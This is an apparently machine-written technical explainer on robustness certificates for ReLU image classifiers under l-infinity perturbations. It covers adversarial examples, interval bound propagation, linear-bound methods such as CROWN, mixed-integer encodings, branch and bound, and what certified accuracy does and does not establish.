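# Robustness certificates for neural networks under l-infinity perturbations: what they prove and what they leave out

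## Adversarial perturbations, ReLU networks and the statement a certificate makes

A robustness certificate for a neural network is a mathematical proof that no small change to a particular input can change the class the network assigns to it. Researchers developed these proofs mainly for image classifiers, after finding that changes too small to see could make the networks misclassify images. Each certificate covers one network, one input and one exactly defined set of changes. The set usually consists of all changes that alter each colour value in the image by at most a fixed amount. The network usually alternates linear layers with a simple function called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU.

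### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a network gives a wrong answer. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the standard illustration. GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then added a faint pattern of noise, which the network labelled "nematode" with 8.2% confidence when given the noise alone. It labelled the altered photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. A person sees no difference between the two photographs, because each pixel value changed by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

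The noise was not random. For every input value, the gradient of the network's error gives the direction in which a small nudge makes the error grow. The attack nudges all values at once, each by the same amount $\varepsilon$ in its own worst direction:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big),$$

where $J(x,y)$ is the training error on image $x$ with correct label $y$. Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect with a single weighted sum. Suppose the sum has $n$ weights of average magnitude $m$. Moving each input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the sum by $\varepsilon m n$. The change to any one value stays at $\varepsilon$ however large the image is, but the effect on the output can grow with the number of values. Random noise of the same size does far less, since its contributions mostly cancel. A classifier that copes well with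 noisy photographs may therefore still fail on the worst photograph nearby, and a certificate is about the worst one.

### How large a change: three norms

Write $\delta = x' - x$ for the change to an image. Three measures of its size dominate the literature:

$$\|\delta\|_1 = \sum_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|.$$

A limit on the l1 norm of a perturbation caps the total change to the image. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) points out that this limit lets an attacker either make large changes to a few values or spread small changes over the image. In practice, l1 attacks tend to alter a few places strongly and, according to *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021), leave most of the image unchanged.

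The l2 norm is ordinary Euclidean distance. Because it squares each change, one large change produces a larger distance than many small ones with the same total. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that an l2 radius of 1.0 lets an attacker change one pixel by 255 brightness steps, 100 pixels by 25 steps, or 1,000 pixels by 8.

An l-infinity bound limits the change to each value in the image separately, with no additional limit on the total change, so the attacker may change every value by the maximum amount at the same time.

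The inputs within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$ form a ball of radius $\varepsilon$. For an image with only two values, the l1 ball is a diamond, the l2 ball a disc and the l-infinity ball a square. With more values, the l-infinity ball is a box, in which each value varies within its own interval independently of the others.

Radii such as 8/255 come from the way computers store images. An 8-bit colour image stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Most software rescales these numbers to between 0 and 1, so one step is 1/255. An l-infinity radius of 8/255 allows every colour value to rise or fall by up to eight steps, about 3% of the full range. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs with 3,072 values each, the table shows what an attacker may do at the radii that Croce and Hein describe as usual.

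| Norm | Usual radius | Largest change if only one value moves | Largest change if all 3,072 values move equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 12 | 255 steps (black to full brightness) | about 1 step |
| l2 | 0.5 | about 127 steps | about 2.3 steps |
| l-infinity | 8/255 | 8 steps | 8 steps |

None of these balls contains another. Changing a single value from 0 to 255 stays inside the l1 ball but goes far outside the l-infinity box. Shifting every value by eight steps gives an l1 norm of about 96, eight times the l1 radius. A proof for one norm at its usual radius therefore does not establish robustness for the other two at theirs.

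Radii are also hard to compare across datasets. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, researchers commonly use l-infinity radii of 0.1 and 0.3, or about 25 and 76 steps. Changes that large would badly degrade many photographs, but people can still read the MNIST digits because nearly every pixel is either ink or blank paper. On every dataset, pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so an attacker can use only the part of the ball that lies within that range.

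### Feed-forward ReLU networks and the margin

A feed-forward ReLU network passes its input through a fixed sequence of layers, with no loops. Call the input $z_0 = x$. Layer $i$ has a matrix of weights $W_i$ and a vector of offsets $b_i$, both of which training has set, and computes

$$\hat z_i = W_i z_{i-1} + b_i, \qquad z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(\hat z_i) = \max(0, \hat z_i),$$

with the maximum taken separately for each entry. The left-hand operation is affine, meaning a linear map plus a constant. The last layer, number $L$, omits the ReLU, and its output $f(x) = \hat z_L$ holds one score per class. The network's answer is the class with the highest score.

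Image classifiers usually contain convolutional layers, which slide a small filter across the picture. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) note in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* that a convolution is also an affine map $Wz + b$. Its matrix has many zeros and repeats the filter's weights from row to row.

If $y$ is the correct class and $j$ a rival, the margin is the difference between their scores:

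$$m_j(x) = f_y(x) - f_j(x).$$

The network is right about $x$ when the margin over every rival is positive.

Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, use a toy network with two inputs and two classes that is small enough to work through by hand:

$$z_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \quad z_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2),$$
$$z_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1 + 3z_2), \quad z_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-z_1 + 2z_2),$$
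$$f_1 = z_3, \quad f_2 = -2z_3 - z_4.$$

At the input $(1, 0)$ the hidden values are $z_1 = z_2 = 1$, $z_3 = 4$ and $z_4 = 1$. The scores are 4 and −9, so the network chooses class 1 with a margin of 13.

### The statement

A certificate for network $f$, input $x$, correct class $y$ and l-infinity radius $\varepsilon$ is a proof that

$$\text{for every } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \text{ and every class } j \ne y: \quad m_j(x') > 0.$$

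Equivalently, the smallest margin across all rivals and all points in the ball must be positive. Verification then becomes an optimisation problem, which is how most of the literature treats it.

The toy network provably assigns the same class to every input in the square of radius 0.5 around $(1,0)$. In this square, $x_1$ is at least 0.5 and $x_2$ lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Both $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ are then at least zero, so the first two ReLUs change nothing, and $z_1 + 3z_2$ equals $4x_1 - 2x_2$, which is at least 1. The margin is $f_1 - f_2 = 3z_3 + z_4$. Since $z_4$ cannot be negative, the margin is at least $3z_3$, hence at least 3. It falls from 13 at $(1,0)$ to 3 at the corner $(0.5, 0.5)$.

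At radius 1 the square reaches the origin, where both scores are zero, and the statement fails. Every smaller radius has a certificate. Kwiatkowska and Zhang call this threshold the maximal safe radius, which is the distance from the input to the nearest point where the decision changes. For a real network it is usually unknown, so researchers bound it. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) describe a proof as giving a lower bound on robustness and a successful attack as giving an upper bound.

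A certificate holds for every $x'$ in the ball, including points that no 8-bit file could store. At a radius of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 different levels, so the ball may contain $17^{3072}$ distinct 8-bit images. That number has about 3,780 digits, so no test could check every image.

The statement covers a single input, so a proof for one photograph of a panda implies nothing about the next photograph. It also uses the same label $y$ for the whole ball, which assumes that every image in the ball still deserves that label.

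### What a verifier returns

A verifier is a program that takes a network, an input and a radius, and tries to settle the statement. It ends in one of three ways:

- certified: the program has established that every margin stays positive throughout the ball;
- counterexample found: the program returns a specific $x'$ in the ball for which some margin is zero or negative;
- undecided: the program has neither, because its method was too coarse or its time ran out.

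Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, call a verifier sound if the property holds whenever the verifier reports that it does. They call it complete if it never returns "unknown" and never reports a violation that does not exist. A sound but incomplete verifier typically replaces the network's true set of possible outputs with a larger set that is easier to compute. If the larger set contains no wrong answer, neither does the true set, and the certificate is valid. If the larger set does contain a wrong answer, that answer may lie outside the true set, so the verifier has to return "unknown". Completeness assumes unlimited time. Under a time limit, complete verifiers can also return "unknown", and on large networks they often do.

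The answers also differ in how easily an outsider can check them. Anyone can test a counterexample by running the network on it, but a report of "certified" usually comes with nothing as easy to check. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules of the field's annual contest, which reflect this difference. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample, earns nothing for an undecided case, and loses 150 points for a wrong result. The organisers generally do not know the right answers, so when two tools disagree, they accept the claim of a violation if and only if the tool making it can produce a valid counterexample. A tool that issues a false certificate therefore loses points only if another tool finds an input that refutes it.

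Most verifiers for ReLU networks are deterministic, and a sound one never certifies an input if the ball around it contains an adversarial example. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Li, Xie and Li (2020), distinguishes these from probabilistic verifiers, which may wrongly certify such an input, but only with a small probability fixed in advance, such as 0.1%. The main probabilistic method is randomized smoothing, which builds a new classifier that returns the class the original network chooses most often when random noise is added to the input. Nobody can compute those frequencies exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them from samples. The error probability is the chance that the samples are misleading enough to produce a wrong certificate, not the fraction of attacks that succeed. The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network.

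### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

To describe a whole network, researchers would like to know its true robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which the statement holds at the chosen radius. Two measurable numbers bound this share, one from below and one from above.

Accuracy under attack is the share of inputs that a network still classifies correctly after a particular attack. It is an upper bound on accuracy under the worst possible perturbations, since a better attack might succeed where this one failed. A common attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many small gradient steps and projects the image back into the ball after each. Gowal and colleagues give an example in which PGD fails to find a misclassified image that exists. A small network seemed robust at radius 0.1 around a handwritten eight, because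 after 200 steps of PGD from each of ten random starting points, it still classified the worst image as an eight. Exhaustive search then found another image in the same ball that the network classified as a two.

Researchers wanted proofs because of failures of this kind on a larger scale. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference of that year and broke six completely and a seventh in part. Those seven had denied attackers a useful gradient without removing the adversarial examples, so they withstood the attacks in their own evaluations but failed against stronger ones.

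Certified accuracy is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and a verifier certifies. With a sound verifier, it is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, because every undecided input counts as a failure even if no adversarial example exists. For one CIFAR-10 network at radius 2/255, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports 79.21% accuracy on unchanged images, 68.39% under AutoAttack (a standard battery of strong attacks) and 65.08% certified accuracy. The true robust accuracy lies between the last two figures. On about 3.3% of the images, the attacks found no adversarial example but the verifier could not prove that none exists.

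The bracket is that narrow because the researchers trained the network with verification in mind. At radius 8/255, they compared such a network with one of the same design trained only to resist attacks. The attack-trained network kept 41.99% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 36.69% for the other. They put its certified accuracy at approximately zero, against 35.84% for the other, but they based that estimate on only the first ten images, none of which the verifier certified within 1,000 seconds. A network certifiable on one image in ten would produce that result about a third of the time. Even if the attack-trained network's certified accuracy were known to be zero, it would be unclear which network is more robust, because its true robust accuracy could be anywhere up to 41.99%, while the other's is between 35.84% and 36.69%.

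## Proofs for a single input: how they are computed and what they establish

Certified accuracy depends on the verifier as well as the network. A network with two inputs and two ReLU units is enough to show how much the choice of verifier can matter.

### A network small enough to verify by hand

The inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ start at $(0,0)$. As before, a hat marks a unit's value before the ReLU:

$$\hat h_1 = x_1 + x_2, \quad \hat h_2 = x_1 - x_2, \quad h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(\hat h_1), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(\hat h_2).$$

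Class A always scores 2.5, and class B scores $h_1 + h_2$. At $(0,0)$ class B scores zero, so the network predicts A with a margin of 2.5. A certificate at radius 1 has to show that the margin $m = 2.5 - h_1 - h_2$ stays positive whenever both inputs lie between −1 and 1.

Interval bound propagation (IBP), the method that requires the least computation, computes a lower and an upper bound for every unit, layer by layer. Both $\hat h_1$ and $\hat h_2$ lie between −2 and 2, so $h_1$ and $h_2$ lie between 0 and 2. If both were 2 at once, class B would score 4 and the margin would be −1.5. IBP therefore returns a lower bound of −1.5, which is negative and so does not prove robustness. The bound is too pessimistic because IBP bounds each unit separately and ignores the dependence between them. $h_1$ reaches 2 only at the corner $(1,1)$, where $h_2$ is zero, and $h_2$ reaches 2 only at $(1,-1)$,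 where $h_1$ is zero.

Linear bounds keep some of it. When a unit's input $\hat h$ lies between −2 and 2, the graph of the ReLU never rises above the straight line that joins its two endpoints, so $h \le 0.5\,\hat h + 1$. Adding this bound for the two units gives

$$h_1 + h_2 \;\le\; 0.5(x_1+x_2) + 0.5(x_1-x_2) + 2 \;=\; x_1 + 2.$$

The two contributions of $x_2$ cancel, which the interval method could not account for. Since $x_1$ is at most 1, class B scores at most 3 and the margin is at least −0.5. The method still fails, though by less. Its remaining error comes from the gap between the line and the ReLU, which is widest at $\hat h = 0$, where the line has height 1 and the ReLU is zero.

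Splitting the square by the signs of $\hat h_1$ and $\hat h_2$ removes that gap:

- If $\hat h_1 < 0$, then $h_1 = 0$. Since $h_2$ is at most 2, the margin is at least 0.5.
- If $\hat h_1 \ge 0$ and $\hat h_2 < 0$, then $h_2 = 0$ and $h_1 = x_1 + x_2$, which is at most 2. The margin is at least 0.5.
- If both are at least zero, then $h_1 + h_2 = 2x_1$, which is at most 2. The margin is again at least 0.5.

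These cases cover every point of the square, so the network outputs A throughout. The bound is exact because the margin at $(1,0)$ is 0.5.

The same calculations work for any radius $\varepsilon$:

| Method | Lower bound on the margin | Value at radius 1 | Certifies every radius below |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | $2.5 - 4\varepsilon$ | −1.5 | 0.625 |
| Linear upper bounds | $2.5 - 3\varepsilon$ | −0.5 | 0.833 |
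| Splitting on signs | $2.5 - 2\varepsilon$ | 0.5 | 1.25 |

At $(1.25, 0)$ the two classes tie, and at $(1.3, 0)$ class B wins with a score of 2.6, so the true limit is 1.25. All three rows use the same network, but splitting certifies the full radius, IBP half of it, and the linear bounds two thirds.

### Interval bound propagation

For a general layer, suppose the incoming values $z_{i-1}$ lie between the vectors $l$ and $u$. Gowal and colleagues work with the centre $\mu = (l+u)/2$ and the half-width $r = (u-l)/2$ of each interval. At the input, $\mu$ is the image itself and every entry of $r$ is $\varepsilon$. An affine layer turns them into

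$$\hat\mu = W_i\,\mu + b_i, \qquad \hat r = |W_i|\, r,$$

where $|W_i|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. The formula for $\hat r$ assumes that each incoming value moves in whichever direction is worst for the unit in question. The values before the ReLU then lie between $\hat\mu - \hat r$ and $\hat\mu + \hat r$. Because the ReLU never decreases, applying it to these two ends gives the interval after it.

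Gowal and colleagues tighten the bounds slightly at the last layer by merging the subtraction of the two scores into the layer's weights. This bounds the difference directly, instead of bounding each score separately and then subtracting. Suppose a hidden unit $h$ ranges from 0 to 2 and the two scores are $h+1$ and $h$. Their difference is always 1, but subtracting their separate intervals, 1 to 3 and 0 to 2, would give a lower bound of only −1.

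IBP takes about as much computation as running the network twice, so it scales to any network that can be run. It is sound but incomplete. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) point out in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* that its bounds are exact for the first layer, because the values in an l-infinity ball vary independently. After that layer the values depend on one another, and the error usually grows with depth. According to Li and colleagues, IBP gives useless bounds on networks with ordinary training, but networks trained with IBP in mind can do well under it.

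### The triangle around an unstable unit

Tighter methods also begin with bounds $l$ and $u$ on each unit's input $\hat z$. If $l \ge 0$, the unit passes its input through unchanged. If $u \le 0$, its output is always zero. In both cases the unit is stable, meaning that it acts as a linear function on the whole ball and causes no difficulty. If $l < 0 < u$, the unit is unstable, and a verifier can enclose its behaviour with three inequalities:

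$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge \hat z, \qquad z \le \frac{u}{u-l}\,(\hat z - l).$$

With $\hat z$ on the horizontal axis and $z$ on the vertical, these describe a triangle with corners at $(l,0)$, $(0,0)$ and $(u,u)$. The ReLU's graph runs along the two lower edges. This triangle relaxation is standard because it is the smallest convex set that contains the graph between $l$ and $u$.

Once triangles replace all the unstable units, every constraint is linear. The margin is linear too, so finding its smallest value is a linear program, which standard software solves in polynomial time. The result is a sound lower bound on the true smallest margin. The method is slow in practice because the verifier solves further linear programs to get good values of $l$ and $u$ for every unit. Li and colleagues report that certifying one image on a typical CIFAR-10 network takes several hours to several days, and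 that the certified radius is usually 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the one a complete verifier finds.

In the worked example, the linear program gives the same bound as the simple upper lines, −0.5, because at the point $(1,0)$ the triangles allow $h_1 = h_2 = 1.5$, whereas the network gives 1 for each. Each triangle relates one unit to its own input and does not constrain several units jointly, which limits every method of this family. Roth (2021), in *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification*, adds that the bounds for one layer depend on the bounds for earlier layers, so errors can amplify in deep networks.

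### Linear bounds carried back to the input

A family of faster methods avoids the linear program by keeping only one lower line and one upper line for each unit. Li and colleagues place Fast-Lin, CROWN and DeepPoly in this family. To bound a margin from below, these methods work backwards through the network:

1. Write the margin as a linear function of the last hidden layer's outputs. The coefficients are differences between two rows of the final weight matrix.
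2. Replace each unit's output by a line in its input. A unit with a positive coefficient gets a line below the ReLU, and a unit with a negative coefficient gets a line above it. Either replacement can only lower the total.
3. Substitute the affine formula $\hat z_i = W_i z_{i-1} + b_i$, which gives a linear function of the previous layer's outputs.
4. Repeat until only the network's input is left.

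The result is a vector $a$ and a number $d$ for which

$$m_j(x') \;\ge\; a^\top x' + d \qquad \text{for every } x' \text{ in the ball.}$$

Minimising a linear function over a box needs no search. Each input value moves independently, so the worst choice lowers $x_i$ by $\varepsilon$ where $a_i$ is positive and raises it by $\varepsilon$ where $a_i$ is negative. Each value then costs $\varepsilon |a_i|$, and the minimum is

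$$a^\top x + d - \varepsilon \sum_i |a_i|.$$

If this number is positive for every rival class, the input has a certificate. In the worked example, the backward pass gives $m \ge 0.5 - x_1$, so $a = (-1, 0)$ and $d = 0.5$. The linear function is 0.5 at the centre, and subtracting $1 \times 1$ gives the −0.5 found earlier. The same sum of absolute values makes the sign-of-the-gradient attack effective on a single weighted sum. Restricting pixels to their valid range still leaves a box, with different limits for each value. For an l2 ball, the Euclidean length of $a$ replaces the sum.

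The lines depend on $l$ and $u$ for each hidden unit. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, obtain $l$ and $u$ from the same procedure. They treat each unit of the second layer as if it were an output, bound it, and then move on to the third layer. Their method, Fast-Lin, uses the upper edge of the triangle and a parallel lower line through the origin, with slope $u/(u-l)$. They note that Eric Wong and Zico Kolter had derived the same layer-by-layer bounds from the dual of the linear program.

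Any lower line through the origin with a slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 is valid. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, exploit this freedom in CROWN. The area between the line and the ReLU is

$$\tfrac12\,\alpha\, l^2 + \tfrac12\,(1-\alpha)\,u^2,$$

which changes linearly with $\alpha$ and is therefore smallest at one of the two ends. CROWN takes slope 1 when $u \ge |l|$ and slope 0 otherwise. For a unit whose input runs from −1 to 3, slope 1 leaves an area of 0.5, while Fast-Lin's slope of 0.75 leaves 1.5. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with 1,024 units in each layer, Zhang and colleagues raised the average certified l-infinity radius from 0.00134 to 0.00169, at the cost of 17 seconds per image instead of 9. Even the larger radius is less than half of one brightness step in an 8-bit image.

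These methods are sound and incomplete. For $L$ layers of $n$ units, the time grows as $L^2 n^3$, because the verifier carries $n$ linear functions back from every layer and each step back multiplies two $n \times n$ matrices. Solving the problem exactly can take exponential time. On small networks where an exact answer was available, Weng and colleagues certified radii within a factor of two to three of the exact value, and their method ran more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex, an early complete verifier.

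The slope that leaves the smallest area is not always best for a particular margin. *Fast and Complete* (2020), which introduced a refinement now known as α-CROWN, tunes the bounds with gradient steps run on parallel hardware.

Every lower slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop tuning at any time and still have a sound result. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) explains that if the verifier also re-tunes the bounds on the hidden units for the margin in question, the result can be tighter than that of a typical linear program, which holds those bounds fixed. Tuning the lower slopes doesn't help in the worked example, because both units have negative coefficients in the margin, so only their upper lines enter the bound.

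### An exact encoding with binary variables

The triangle becomes exact with one additional variable per unstable unit. Tjeng and colleagues introduce a binary variable $a$, which is 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is not, and impose

$$z \ge 0, \quad z \ge \hat z, \quad z \le u\,a, \quad z \le \hat z - l\,(1-a), \quad a \in \{0,1\}.$$

If $a = 0$, the third inequality forces $z = 0$, and the second then requires $\hat z \le 0$. If $a = 1$, the fourth inequality forces $z = \hat z$, and the first then requires $\hat z \ge 0$. The constraints therefore hold exactly when $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(\hat z)$. If $a$ may take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints describe the triangle again.

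The whole network is written as a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be whole numbers and everything else is linear. Solvers for these programs are complete, but in the worst case their running time doubles with each unstable unit.

Tjeng and colleagues used this encoding to determine, for every MNIST test image, whether a network of 4,804 units correctly classifies all images within radius 0.1. It does for 95.62% of the test set, and those images have certificates. The remaining 4.38% includes the images the network gets wrong without any attack. PGD had found failures for only 4.11% of the test set, and the best earlier verifier had left 5.82% without a certificate. Of the 10,000 test images, PGD had therefore missed 27 failures, and the earlier verifier had failed to certify 144 robust images.

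The number of unstable units affects running time far more than network size. The network above had about 121 unstable units per image and took 3.5 seconds on average. A network of the same design, trained against attacks instead of for verification, had 546 and took 136 seconds, and about 3% of its images remained undecided after 20 minutes each. The number of unstable units does not fully explain the running time, however. Two other networks had about 300 each, but the one with 48,064 units in total took 46 seconds and the one with 500 units took 312. Simple bounds had already ruled out nearly seven of the nine rival classes on average for the larger network, but none for the smaller one.

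Much of the practical work therefore goes into determining the units' signs before the solver starts. Tjeng and colleagues compute interval bounds first and solve a linear program for a unit only if those bounds leave its sign undetermined. They also compute all bounds for the specific ball being checked. When they instead used bounds valid for every possible image, the average time on the 4,804-unit network rose from 3.5 to 58 seconds.

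Xu, Zhang and Du (2026), in *SART*, reduce the number of binary variables. When a solver minimises a margin, a last-layer unit with a positive coefficient needs no binary variable, because the minimisation already pushes its output down to the two lower edges of the triangle, where the ReLU lies. Units with negative coefficients still need one. Xu and colleagues show that this halves the number of binary variables in the last layer when a verifier computes both ends of an interval, and that earlier layers allow no such saving unless P = NP. Their verifier treats each layer in turn as the last one, and it cut verification time by up to 58% compared with the program of Tjeng and colleagues.

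### Branch and bound

Most current complete verifiers combine quickly computed bounds with the case-splitting of the worked example. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the basic algorithm as a queue of subproblems in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*. The verifier takes a subproblem from the queue and computes a lower bound on the margin. If the bound is positive, that subproblem is finished. Otherwise the verifier picks an unstable unit, splits the subproblem into one where the unit's input is negative and one where it is not, and puts both in the queue. The proof is complete when the queue is empty.

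In the worked example, the first bound is −0.5. Splitting on $\hat h_1$ proves the negative case, with a bound of 0.5. In the positive case, the bound stays at −0.5 because at $(1,1)$ the line for $h_2$ still allows a value of 1 where the true value is zero. A second split, on $\hat h_2$, completes the proof after five subproblems.

Splitting on a unit makes it linear in each branch. If the verifier has to split every unstable unit, the whole network is linear in each remaining branch and a linear program gives the exact minimum there, so the method is complete. With $k$ unstable units there may be $2^k$ such branches, so the method is practical only when most branches finish early. The choice of which unit to split next and the quality of the bounds are therefore important. Ren and colleagues found that bounds nearly always improve as a branch gets deeper, so they split several units at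 once and skipped the subproblems in between, which reduced average running time by 17% to 30%.

After a split, plain bound propagation replaces the split unit with the correct line but still minimises over the whole box, including inputs that violate the branch's condition. Suppose one input $x$ runs from −1 to 1, the branch requires $x \ge 0$, and the lower bound on the margin is $x + 0.5$. Its minimum over the box is −0.5, at $x = -1$, which lies outside the branch. Subtracting $\beta x$ for some $\beta \ge 0$ corrects this. It cannot raise the function inside the branch, so the new bound is still valid there. With $\beta = 1$ the function is 0.5 everywhere, which proves that the margin is positive on the branch.

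*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and Xu, 2021) attaches such a multiplier to every split and tunes the multipliers and the slopes together by gradient steps. It reports running up to three orders of magnitude faster than branch and bound with linear programs. Part of the gain comes from hardware, because the calculation consists of matrix multiplications and a graphics processor can therefore bound thousands of subproblems at once, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes. The widely used verifier α,β-CROWN tries the tuned slopes first and splits only if they fail.

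A verifier can also split the input box instead of the units. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes this for control systems, where the verifier works on tens of thousands of smaller boxes at once. Cutting the worked example's square at $x_2 = 0$ raises the linear bound from −0.5 to about −0.17 in each half, which is still negative, so the proof would need further cuts. The approach suits networks with few inputs, because halving the range of each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values once would produce $2^{3072}$ boxes.

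Cutting planes are extra linear constraints that remove part of a relaxation but none of the real network's behaviour. In the worked example, $h_1 + h_2 \le 2$ holds everywhere in the square, but the two triangles do not imply it, so adding it would certify the network without splitting. The hard part is finding useful cuts. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) takes them from a mixed-integer solver and includes them in bound propagation, which stays sound as long as the cuts are valid. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) derives them from finished branches. If the verifier has shown that no counterexample has two particular units both active, it can exclude that combination in every other branch.

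### What one certificate covers

The methods differ in how much computation they need and how often they succeed, but at the same radius, a sound proof from IBP establishes the same result as one from branch and bound. Both show that, leaving aside rounding errors in the computation, the network gives the same answer for every input in the box. The proof doesn't depend on how someone finds a point in the box, so it covers attacks that nobody has invented yet and attackers who know every weight.

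The certificate also covers random noise, provided the noise stays inside the box. If normally distributed noise has a standard deviation of half the radius, about 140 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image will typically change by more than the radius, so the certificate will almost never apply. With a standard deviation of one fifth of the radius, the whole image stays inside the box about 99.8% of the time.

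A proof for one radius also holds for every smaller one, but it does not show how the network behaves just outside the box. Retraining the network, removing some of its weights or storing the weights with fewer bits produces a different function, which needs its own proof.

A missing certificate is proof of an adversarial example only if a complete verifier has finished running. Between radius 0.833 and radius 1.25, linear bounds fail on the worked example even though no adversarial example exists. The same happens on real networks. For one MNIST network at radius 0.3, an earlier incomplete method left 41.98% of the test images without a certificate. Tjeng and colleagues reduced that share to 24.19%, so nearly 18% of the test images were robust but the earlier method had not certified them. Under a time limit, an incomplete verifier can also certify images that a complete one does not. On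 the 500-unit network, an incomplete verifier certified 372 images on which the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues had run out of time.

### Stable answers and correct answers

A certificate shows that the network gives every image in the box the same label, but that label may not be correct for all of them. If the box contains an image that belongs to another class, the certificate guarantees that the network misclassifies that image.

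Definitions differ on whether the network must classify the original input correctly. Li and colleagues require the network to give the true label throughout the ball, while Ren and colleagues require only that it keep the label it assigned to the original input. Under the second definition, a network that labels every image "cat" is robust at every radius. In the worked example, raising the score of class A from 2.5 to 25 would extend the certified radius to 12.5, whether or not A is the correct label. Certified accuracy avoids this problem because it counts only test images that the network classifies correctly.

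### Certificates for new inputs

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier certifies. It estimates the same share for new images if they come from the same source as the test images and nobody tuned the network or the verifier on the test set. A result of 65% has a margin of sampling error of about one percentage point on 10,000 images and about nine points on 100. Roth calls generalizing from verified to unverified examples one of the key questions for robust training.

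The average cannot be used to tell which new images belong to the 65%, and it may not hold for images from another camera or hospital. It also applies only if images arrive at random. An attacker who can choose which image to alter will look for one among the remaining 35%.

To certify a new input, we can run the verifier on it. This needs no label, since the verifier can test whether the network's own prediction is stable, as Zhang and colleagues do. The certificate is useful even if the input has already been attacked. If an attacker moved each value of the original image by at most $\varepsilon$, the original lies within $\varepsilon$ of the altered image, so a certificate of radius $\varepsilon$ around the altered image proves that the network gives both the same answer.

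An attacker can still try to prevent certification. In the worked example, moving the input from $(0,0)$ to $(0.5, 0)$ leaves the answer unchanged but reduces the largest certifiable radius from 1.25 to 0.75. A certificate of radius $\varepsilon$ is sure to exist after any attack of size $\varepsilon$ only if the network is robust at radius $2\varepsilon$ around the original image.

Answers certified at run time can also be stable mistakes, meaning wrong answers that stay the same under every allowed perturbation. The certificate does not show the user whether an answer is correct, and certified accuracy does not measure how common stable mistakes are, because it counts both them and uncertified images as failures. Speed limits the choice of method. IBP adds roughly as much computation as two more runs of the network, whereas the exact solver of Tjeng and colleagues needed seconds to minutes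 per image even on small MNIST networks. Any system also needs a rule for inputs on which the verifier fails, such as passing them to a person or accepting the answer without a proof.

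## Surveys of the field: why l-infinity balls and ReLU networks dominate

The verifiers described so far mostly handle ReLU networks and l-infinity balls, as does most of the published work. Certificates can be defined for any network and any set of inputs, but the field has focused on this pairing for both mathematical and historical reasons.

### What the counts show

Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, list 39 works from 2010 to 2021 that propose an algorithm or tool for verifying robustness, and record which perturbations and activation functions each one supports. An activation function is the nonlinear function that a unit applies to its weighted sum. Examples are ReLU and the older sigmoid and tanh, which are smooth S-shaped curves that level off at both ends.

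| What the work covers | Works out of 39 |
|---|---|
| l-infinity, alone or with other norms | 27 |
| l-infinity alone | 21 |
| l2, always with other norms | 5 |
| l1 alone, or l1 and l2 | 2 |
| a fixed region of inputs instead of a norm | 10 |
| ReLU, alone or with other activations | 37 |
| ReLU alone | 23 |
| ReLU, sigmoid and tanh | 13 |

L-infinity became dominant only after 2017. Two of the nine works dated 2017 or earlier use it, compared with 25 of the 30 later works. The other five later works specify a fixed region. ReLU became dominant earlier. Two works, from 2010 and 2015, support only the sigmoid, and all the others support ReLU.

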